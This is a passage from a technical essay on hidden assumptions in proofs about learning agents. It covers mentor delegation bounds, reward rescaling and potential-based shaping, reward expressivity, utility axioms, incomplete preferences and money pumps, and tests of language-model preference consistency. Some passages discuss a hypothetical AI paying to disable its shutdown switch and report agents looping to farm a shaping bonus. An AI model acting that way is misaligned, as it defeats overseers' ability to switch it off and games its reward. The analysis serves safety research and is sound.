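Kosoy's bounds depend on the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer and the hypotheses stay the same, the bound on regret per step falls by a factor of 10, while the number of delegations grows only by about a factor of 10. Delegating every time wouldn't achieve this. In the corridor, no action is fatal, so an adviser who pushes left or right at random counts as satisfactory, and a robot that always deferred to that adviser would do badly.

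These bounds apply only when the MDP has finitely many states and the agent sees the state. Cohen and colleagues drop both restrictions with an agent called Mentee, which bases its decisions on its whole history. Mentee lets a mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and otherwise chooses the action that looks best given what it has learned. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that copying a mentor can be safer than relying on one to veto dangerous actions. A person may never carry out a complicated, disastrous sequence of actions, simply because it is unfamiliar, but may also fail to recognise the danger when a machine proposes it.

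Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee for MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible errors, which they believe is the first of its kind. They define regret as the difference between the agent's reward and the mentor's when both start in the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. An agent that enters the bad door while its mentor enters the good one accumulates regret forever. The agent starts with no information about the environment, but it is given a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

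Because the agent may never see the same state twice, it has to rely on similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby state, the resulting probabilities differ from those of the mentor's action in the current state by at most a constant times the distance between the states. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and acts on the prediction if it has seen the mentor take that action in a state that is close enough. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

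The last reduction in the proof turns a guarantee about avoiding catastrophe into one about reward. Avoiding catastrophe in an environment doesn't imply a high reward there, since an agent can be safe and useless. But this agent never observes rewards or the chance of catastrophe, so its behavior can't depend on them, and its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption. Some of these definitions describe the agent's chances of reaching the states that the mentor would have reached. Plaut and colleagues apply the guarantee to these definitions to show that the agent's regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe. That bound shrinks as T grows, so the regret per step approaches zero.

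It does so very slowly, as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge. If a state is described by n numbers, their bounds on the regret per step and on the fraction of steps at which the agent asks for help both shrink roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls to 1% after 10⁸ steps when n = 1 and after 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10. These are upper bounds, so an agent might do better, but they don't guarantee that an agent with a complicated view of the world will become self-sufficient in any realistic time. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

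Plaut and colleagues still assume that the agent sees the full state. Their theorem doesn't need any state to recur, but we can't remove this assumption just by treating the history as the state. The theorem also needs states to be points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, where nearby points call for similar actions. A history of 50 sensor readings would have 50 dimensions, and the bound would take about 10²⁰⁴ steps to reach 1%. Two long histories can also be identical except for one early reading, such as a sign that showed which door was safe. Unless the measure of similarity puts these histories far apart, the agent will treat the second as familiar and walk through the wrong door without asking.

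## Assuming that rewards can be rescaled, reshaped or read off the current state

The calculation that a robot with hidden states needs to plan only 66 steps ahead is based on rewards between 0 and 1. If the actual rewards range from −50 to 150, one usually adds 50 to each and divides by 200. Dividing is harmless, but adding a constant can reverse the agent's preferences if the agent can affect how long the run lasts.

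Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k multiplies every policy's value by k, so the ranking of policies stays the same and regret becomes k times as large. In the corridor with a charger in cell 5, a robot that first pushes left has a regret of about 1.5. If the reward at the charger is 100 per step instead of 1, the regret is about 150, so a theorem that bounds regret still holds once we multiply its bound by 100.

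Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of an endless run adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, every value in the corridor rises by 10. The ranking of policies and the regret stay the same, but regret as a proportion of the best achievable value falls. The robot that first pushes left gets 81% of that value before the change and 92% after it.

### When the agent controls the ending

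Suppose cell 5 contains an exit instead of a charger, and the run ends when the robot gets there. The robot starts in cell 3 and earns −1 per step until it leaves. If it always pushes right, it takes about 2.2 steps on average, and its discounted value is about −2.08. If it pushes left forever, its value is −10, so the best policy is to go straight to the exit.

Adding 2 to every reward gives the robot 1 per step. Hurrying is then worth 2.08 and staying forever is worth 10, so the best policy is never to leave. Any constant above 1 has this effect, because it makes each additional step increase the robot's return. The robot receives the constant more times by staying longer. If every run lasted 20 steps, adding 2 would raise the value of every policy equally.

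We can repair the reduction by treating the exit as a state where the robot remains forever, earning 0 per step before the change and 2 per step after it. Both policies then gain 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so hurrying is worth 17.92 and staying is worth 10.

Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 needs the same care. In the exit corridor this means adding 1, so the robot earns 0 per step inside and 1 per step after leaving. If the model omits the steps after the exit, every policy earns 0 and the robot has no reason to leave. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this problem in reward functions generated by language models, where bonuses given at every step can favor longer runs or delayed endings.

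### Cutting off large rewards

Rescaling can't bound rewards that have no upper limit. A proof might instead truncate them, replacing every reward above some limit with the limit itself. This can change which action is best. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 3 and a risky one gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, 5 to 3. If we truncate rewards at 4, its average falls to 2, so the safe action becomes better. Dividing all the rewards by 10 would keep the risky action ahead, 0.5 to 0.3.

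A smoother method of bounding rewards has the same defect. Replacing each reward r with r/(1 + r) preserves the order of the rewards, but the safe action then yields 0.75 and the risky one 0.45 on average. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which explains why. If an agent ranks gambles by expected utility, multiplying its utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant preserves the ranking, but any other change alters its ranking of some gambles. Truncation can change even choices that involve no chance, because rewards add up. One reward of 10 is better than two rewards of 3, but after truncation at 4 it is worse.

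Truncation is approximately harmless if large rewards are rare enough. Suppose it lowers the expected reward per step by at most 0.001 under every policy, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Then no policy's value falls by more than 0.01, and the best policy for the truncated rewards has a value within 0.01 of the optimum under the original rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers also change rewards to help agents learn. A robot that earns a reward only at its destination gets no guidance until it happens to arrive, so a designer may add rewards for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

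F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This sum telescopes. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. In an endless run with bounded potentials, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the run can end, the designer has to set the potential of every end state to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does.

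If the potential in the exit corridor is minus the number of cells to the exit, it is −2 in cell 3, −1 in cell 4 and 0 at the exit. With γ = 0.9, moving from cell 3 to cell 4 adds 1.1 and moving from cell 4 to the exit adds 1, for a discounted total of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. A robot that stays in cell 3 forever gets 0.2 at every step, and its discounted total is also 2.

Shaping also explains what went wrong when we added 2 to every reward. If every cell has a potential of −20 and the exit has 0, F is 2 for each step inside the corridor and 20 for the step that reaches the exit. Every policy's return then rises by exactly 20. Adding only 2 on the last step leaves out the other 18, which makes up for the 2s the agent stops receiving when the run ends.

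Shaping therefore preserves regret and, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the order of all policies. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that if we know nothing about the environment or its rewards, shaping and rescaling are the only changes based on single transitions that are certain to preserve the optimal policies (restated in Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to get around this limit in 2015 with a method for converting any Markovian reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

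### The speed of learning

Shaping can change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates of the actions' values are the potentials. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof doesn't cover some learning methods, such as those that use neural networks. But it shows why the choice of potential matters, since an agent learns faster from good initial estimates than from bad ones. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrarily large amount.

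*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured the effect of shaping on agents without memory that saw only the squares near them. The shaping terms telescope along every path, so the guarantee covers these agents too, apart from a small error when a time limit cuts off a run. In one task, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. Without shaping, the success rate averaged 0.56 over training. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised it to 0.84. A potential based on straight-line distance gave 0.45, but the difference from 0.56 could easily be due to chance.

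The straight-line potential also increased the share of runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps, from 23% without shaping to 53%. Lava ends the run, so its potential has to be zero, like the goal's, while every square where the run continues has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava immediately adds about 0.5 to the reward, while the best step toward the goal adds about 0.12. The additions come to the same total over a whole run whether it ends in lava or at the goal, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned what it gives up by stepping into lava.

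A path-based potential doesn't always help either. When a wall replaced the lava and the agents had a narrower view, three of the ten runs with this potential never learned the task, though all ten runs without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not determine why. They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. None of the 20 runs with it learned the task, because the agents went in loops collecting the bonus.

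We can add or remove potential-based shaping without loss of generality in a theorem about optimal agents, but not in one about how quickly or safely an agent learns.

### Different uses tolerate different changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply the test of the preserved conclusion systematically in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They consider many things computed from a reward function and determine which changes to the reward leave each one unchanged. The table compares four changes, assuming the discount factor and end states stay the same.

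| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Boltzmann-rational policy | Optimal policies in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Same | Can change | Same |
| Add potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribute over next states | Same | Same | Can change |
| Truncate | Can change | Can change | Can change |

A Boltzmann-rational agent is a common model of an imperfect person. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β determines how reliably it picks the best action. In cell 4 of the corridor with the charger, pushing right is worth about 1.68 more than pushing left. With β = 1, the agent pushes right 84% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 97%. Even multiplying rewards by a constant is therefore not harmless in a theorem about such agents,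 unless we also divide β by that constant.

Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a push to the right from cell 4 earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the motors slip. A second reward function gives 0 for success and 9 for a slip. With motors that work 90% of the time, both average 0.9, so they lead to the same behavior. But if we install motors that never slip, the average is 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

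Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose effects differ between the old environment and the new one, some redistribution produces exactly those expected rewards in the new environment and changes nothing in the old one. A reward function inferred only from behavior in a simulator is therefore not guaranteed to be right for a real machine whose motors differ slightly.

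The result applies to rewards that depend on the next state. Proofs often replace such a reward with its average over next states, r(s, a), as we did when defining Q*. This is harmless in a fixed environment, but if the environment changes, we have to recompute the average from the original rewards.

Developers also infer rewards by asking people which of two runs is better. People who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the runs. If developers know only that run A is better than run B and B is better than run C, they can't tell whether an even chance of A or C is better than a certain B. People who make Boltzmann-rational errors reveal more. They make more mistakes when two runs are close in value, so their error rates indicate the size of the difference. This advantage requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed pattern exactly.

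### Tasks that a reward on the current state can't express

These results all assume that a reward function is given. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a suitable reward function always exists for a task. A Markov reward depends only on the current transition (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). They considered three kinds of task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs) and found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

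Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For example, suppose a robot must deliver two parcels, one to the east wing and one to the west wing, in either order. The state is which parcel it is carrying. The first parcel earns e₁ if the robot takes it east and w₁ if it takes it west, and the second earns e₂ or w₂ respectively.

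"East, then west" must be better than "west, then west", so e₁ + w₂ > w₁ + w₂, and therefore e₁ > w₁. But "west, then east" must also be better than "east, then east", so w₁ + e₂ > e₁ + e₂, and therefore w₁ > e₁, which contradicts the first result. Discounting the second reward makes no difference, because e₂ and w₂ cancel. Abel and colleagues also give the more natural example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

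We can express the parcel task if we add the first parcel's destination to the state. The reward for the second parcel is then 1 if it goes to the other wing and 0 if it doesn't. We need this memory only to calculate the reward, because a robot that always takes the first parcel east and the second west does the task without remembering anything.

Using the whole history as the state would also work, but then no state could recur. A reward machine is often a better choice. This finite-state machine tracks progress on the task and determines the reward, and *FORM* (2025) describes its state as an external memory. If the robot has two parcels to deliver every day, the machine only has to store one destination at a time. The environment combined with the machine stays finite and can still be communicating. But an ordinary reward machine can't keep an unlimited count, so it couldn't check whether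 each wing has received the same number of parcels over an unlimited period. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that require counting.

Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can always specify a set of deterministic policies. For the parcels, one reward could count deliveries to the east wing and another could count deliveries to the west wing, and both counts would have to reach 1.

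Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The counterexamples are therefore not isolated, although a random set of policies is unlikely to resemble a task that anyone would set. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

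*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) interprets the original result as a limit on one way of representing goals. That seems right for the parcel task, since enlarging the state is enough to express the task.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, claims that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out what has to be true of an agent's preferences for this to hold. They consider preferences between histories and between gambles over histories, and use five axioms:

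1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this excludes goals that the agent can't compare.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
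4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They guarantee a utility u for every history, and we can then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it increases u. This reward may depend on the whole history. If the fifth axiom also holds, and only then, there is a Markov reward r such that

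u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The parcel task violates the fifth axiom because it is better to take the second parcel west if the first went east, and east if the first went west. Multiplying a single difference by nonnegative numbers can't make it positive in one case and negative in the other.

The theorem also accounts for the exit corridor. We can add a constant to the utilities of whole histories, but we can only multiply the Markov reward by a positive factor, because adding a constant to every step would favor longer histories over shorter ones.

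Some goals violate independence instead. One example is the goal of the earlier agent, which earns a reward only by working but has to keep its expected cost within a budget. Working for certain would exceed the budget, so resting is better. But if we mix each option with an even chance of resting, the preference reverses, because the mixture that includes work stays within the budget and earns more.

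Risk aversion can violate both axioms. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose it wants to maximise its average total reward minus three times the variance. It should choose the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1 and so a score of 1. Always choosing 1 would score only 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state, which is enough to make choosing the opposite optimal. But the agent also prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, and a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. These preferences violate independence. Enlarging the state cannot fix this, because an agent that maximises an expected reward always satisfies independence, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

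## Assuming that the agent has a utility function

Many proofs about agents begin by letting u be the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The usual justification is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that an agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These are the first four of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis.

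To see what each axiom contributes, suppose a robot prefers a full battery to a half-full one and a half-full one to an empty one. Let a full battery have utility 1 and an empty one utility 0. The robot chooses between a half-full battery for certain and a gamble that gives a full battery with probability p and an empty one otherwise. If the robot is indifferent at p = 0.7, a half-full battery has utility 0.7. Continuity rules out a robot that refuses the gamble at every p below 1. Independence lets us replace a half-full battery with the equivalent gamble wherever it is a prize in a larger gamble. Every gamble then reduces to one with some overall chance of a full battery, and transitivity lets us rank the original gambles by that chance.

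Completeness guarantees that at each p the robot either prefers one option or is exactly indifferent. Without it, the robot might prefer the gamble when p is above 0.8, prefer the half-full battery when p is below 0.4, and neither prefer one option nor be indifferent when p is in between. The half-full battery would then have a range of possible utilities instead of a single number.

The claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms is a prediction about machines. It is separate from the theorem, which contains nothing about losses, competence or AI. To assume a utility function "without loss of generality", a proof needs a reduction that covers agents without one, and neither the theorem nor the prediction provides it.

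### Gaps and indifference

An agent that always chooses something when it has to can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has a job offer in Paris (A), the same offer with slightly higher pay (A+), and an offer in Lima (B). She prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer any improved version of A to B, including A+. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, she has a preferential gap between A and B, and her preferences are incomplete.

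Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A. No utility function represents these preferences, because treating "no preference" as equal utility would give u(A+) = u(B) = u(A), which contradicts u(A+) > u(A).

### A money pump and the policy that escapes it

The usual argument for completeness is that agents with incomplete preferences can make choices that leave them worse off. Suppose the woman has A+. Someone offers to swap it for B, and later to swap B for A. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might accept both and end up with A when she could have kept A+. A series of trades like this is a money pump, because whoever arranges it can keep the difference in pay.

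This pump is weaker than the one for an agent with circular preferences. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay for each exchange because it prefers what it gets. The woman's preferences permit the losing trades but don't require them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that she can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she trades A+ for B, she later refuses to trade B for A.

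This policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. If it did, it would have to forbid some option X, because X is worse than an option Z she had turned down, and leave her with only an option Y that is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than Z. She would have known in advance that giving up Z could lead only to something worse, so she would have kept it. If she can't foresee the offers, she may still end up with something worse than she could have had, but so may someone with a utility function.

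An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by refusing any option worse than one it gave up earlier, but this policy requires memory. For example, an agent might prefer A+ to A but have no preference between B and either one. If it holds B and is offered A, it must refuse if it gave up A+ for B, but it may accept if it had B from the start. A proof that assumes memoryless agents excludes this policy, so it can't also show what every agent with incomplete preferences must do.

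### Gains left unclaimed

A memoryless agent can avoid the pump by refusing every exchange between options it can't compare, but this has a drawback. John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate the drawback in *Why Not Subagents?* by modeling an agent with incomplete preferences as two people who share a pizza and can each veto an exchange. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either.

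Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and John vetoes it. If they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni, and David vetoes it. On average, John gets 1.5 and David gets 2. If they agree beforehand to give up these two vetoes, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

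The agreement doesn't always benefit both of them. If they start with anchovy three times in four, the agreement reduces David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising whether the agreement binds David. If it binds him with probability ⅓, the chance of anchovy stays at ¾, the other ¼ shifts from mushroom to pepperoni, and both gain 0.25.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, and that an agent avoids dominated strategies only if it maximises a utility function. They also list weaknesses in their argument. John and David need the same beliefs about future offers, and they think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. They may also have to change the agreement as they learn more.

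In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument considers only one decision rule, a short-sighted veto. An agent could instead look at all its available plans, pick one that no other plan beats, and carry it out. It would then collect the gains without acquiring a preference between mushroom and anchovy.

Both sides are partly right. Suppose an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when at least one of its several utility functions ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. If the agent has finitely many plans and can randomise among them, every plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted average of those utility functions. So within a single plan, Thornley's far-sighted agent acts like a utility maximiser. But its preferences don't determine the weights, so the weights could differ between situations. The agent might then choose B over A+ in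 one situation and A over B in another, and no utility function with u(A+) > u(A) allows both choices.

How much this freedom matters depends on how many of the agent's choices one plan covers. If one plan covers both choices, the agent ends up with B and A when it could have had A+ and B. Thornley's escape policy would prevent this, because an agent that has turned down A+ for B must not later choose A over B. An agent following the policy therefore acts more and more as if its preferences were complete, and its early, arbitrary choices determine which complete preferences it appears to have. A system that handles many unrelated tasks, with no plan or memory that covers them all, wouldn't have the same reason to act this way.

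### Will advanced systems satisfy the axioms?

Writers on AI risk have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments need a further assumption about what agents do when they have no preference, and an agent that follows the escape policy violates it.

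Thornley's critics reply that a theorem can be relevant to AI even if nobody has proved that real systems satisfy its axioms. This is a reasonable defence of expected utility as a model, since engineers often use idealised models, but it doesn't show that the general case reduces to the case of agents with utility functions, as "without loss of generality" requires.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) divides the argument about AI into three premises and rejects them all. The first is that a money pump supports each axiom, but Bales finds none for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid some disaster whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion, which is odd but doesn't guarantee a loss. On completeness, he is more sympathetic to the argument than Thornley is. He suspects that the money pump works if the aim is only to model how a system behaves, though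 he doesn't defend this in detail.

The second premise is that systems as capable as people won't be exploitable. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the necessary offers. Someone that determined could also lie to the system, and satisfying the axioms wouldn't prevent that. Bales notes that companies operate under intense competition even though their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation and development effort that could go into other abilities. Bales expects development to push systems toward expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face, but not necessarily very close to it.

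The third premise, that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do, holds only if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for the original apple. Without such a restriction, we can still call the agent a utility maximiser by saying that it values a banana most at the first exchange, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third.

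### A toy coherence theorem

One simple theorem makes such a restriction and doesn't involve traders. An agent moves through a deterministic environment for a fixed number of steps. It observes the current state and chooses each action based on that state and the time. Only the final state has value. The theorem identifies the policies that can't be optimal unless every final state has the same value.

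Suppose a robot can go from any of three rooms to any other at each step, but always stays where it starts. If this policy is optimal, room 1 must be worth at least as much as room 2, because the robot could have gone from room 1 to room 2. Room 2 must also be worth at least as much as room 1, because it could have gone the other way. The same reasoning applies to room 3, so all three rooms must have equal value. If the robot instead stays in rooms 1 and 2 but goes from room 3 to room 1, its policy is optimal when the first two rooms are worth 1 and the third is worth 0.

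In general, an optimal agent's final state must be worth at least as much as every other final state it could have reached. If these comparisons form a loop, every state in the loop must have the same value. If some loop includes all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some utility function that gives them different values.

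If the values are uniform, every policy is optimal and the theorem rules out nothing. The theorem also assigns every final state a number, which assumes complete preferences over those states. The robot that stays put might neither prefer any of the three rooms to another nor be indifferent between them. The theorem therefore shows which behavior is incompatible with competently pursuing a non-uniform utility function over final states, but not that a competent agent must have a utility function.

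The restriction to final states is essential because if we could also reward earlier steps, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. The proof also requires a visible state, because it assigns a value to each earlier state. The theorem doesn't cover Thornley's escape policy, which depends on which options the agent has turned down. We could add a record of those options to the state, but then final states with different records would count as different outcomes, and fewer comparisons would form loops.

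The theorem passes the stability test. If the robot that stays put always ends within ε of the best value it could have reached, no two rooms can differ in value by more than ε. The errors can add up in longer loops.

### Replacing an agent with one that has a utility function

If an agent has finitely many options and its preferences don't form a cycle, we can list the options so that better ones come before worse ones. In the job example, Lima can go above both Paris offers, between them or below them. Each list defines a utility function, and an agent that follows it never violates the original preferences. So we can map each such agent with gaps to an agent without them.

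The map keeps every original preference, so it is harmless in a theorem about whether some choice rule compatible with the agent's preferences avoids money pumps, but not in a theorem about shutdown. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people switch them off. Let B now mean that people switch the system off, A+ that it keeps running, and A that it keeps running after paying to disable the switch. With a gap between B and each of the other two, the system does not prefer paying to being switched off, although it might still pay arbitrarily unless its designers add a further rule. If we complete its preferences by putting B last, it prefers paying to being switched off, and if we put B first, it prefers being switched off to running.

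A proof that no utility maximiser can both do useful work and accept shutdown would not automatically extend to agents with gaps in their preferences. But Wentworth and Lorell's argument is a reason to be cautious about relying on this exception. If training or self-modification tends to complete a system's preferences, a gap that designers included for safety may not last.

### How consistent current models are

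In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the theoretical case that AI will inevitably seek power rests on a hidden assumption that AI models pursue "a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his view, models instead inherit a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from. He also expects models' long-term coherence to increase as they become more capable, and he considers coherent, destructive behaviour a real danger.

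One commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of the essay, replied that the single goal is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. They argued that even an agent with a complicated utility function can devote almost all its resources to one thing, if the value of everything else levels off sooner. That may be true of some utility functions, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have one. The single-goal assumption that Amodei criticizes is also narrower than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which allow an agent to value thousands of things at once.

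Several groups have measured how well a utility function describes language models' choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had fewer circular preferences and that a fitted utility function predicted their choices more accurately. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings correctly predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

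A utility function can predict a model's choices with high accuracy even if the model can be money-pumped. Suppose a model's choices among ten options follow a perfect ranking, except that it chooses the third option over the first. The ranking predicts 44 of the 45 comparisons, or 98%, but the model's preferences among the first three options form a cycle. This hardly affects a theorem's prediction about an average choice, but it refutes the conclusion that nobody could exploit the model.

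*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests seven open-weight models for inconsistencies that random error around a single ranking can't explain. The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. Suppose a model has one ranking and makes independent random errors. If it chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition by more than chance could explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old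 woman rather than the athlete.

Preferential gaps could produce such violations. If the woman with the job offers chose at random whenever she had no preference, she would choose A+ over A every time, A over B half the time, and A+ over B half the time. The condition requires her to choose A+ over B every time. A mixture of two complete rankings, one with Lima first and one with Lima last, would produce the same frequencies. Chawla and colleagues found that such mixtures often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

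These results don't establish that the models have several sets of values, because, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge, errors shared between comparisons could produce the same pattern. The models were also inconsistent about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in another, which is confusion rather than a conflict of values. The models were fairly small, and a single ranking fitted the comparisons made by one of the largest, Gemma 4 31B, in three of the four tasks, though not for jokes.

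Tests of whether language models have complete preferences often measure something else. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. A model with many gaps in its preferences would score perfectly if it always picked one of the options. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts how often a model picks the same option when the order is reversed. A model that is exactly indifferent and always picks the first option would fail, although completeness allows indifference. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and check whether the model then consistently picks it.

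Consistency can also fail when the answers are amounts of money. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined language models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a book, it should also estimate that $10 would make up for exchanging the lamp for the book. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the estimates. These were judgments about other people's preferences, not the models' own choices.

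Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models did better work for outcomes that were higher in the rankings they had fitted. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who couldn't see the prompt preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome to the work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The models had room to improve, since urging them to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. A utility function that accurately predicts a model's answers about outcomes may therefore poorly predict how hard the model works to bring them about.

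## Assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses and that the agent stands outside its world

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities as well as utilities. Proofs about learning agents usually give the agent a prior over hypotheses about its environment and assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent and Kosoy's delegating agent both depend on this assumption. It can't be made without loss of generality, because if all of a learner's hypotheses are false, adding the truth to them would produce a different learner with different beliefs, and we would already have to know the truth to add it.

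### What a true hypothesis is worth

A Bayesian learner predicts each observation by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. Let ξ(x) be the probability that it initially gives to a whole sequence of observations x, and let P be a hypothesis with prior probability w. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term wP(x), and no other term is negative, ξ(x) is at least wP(x). Taking logarithms gives

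−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

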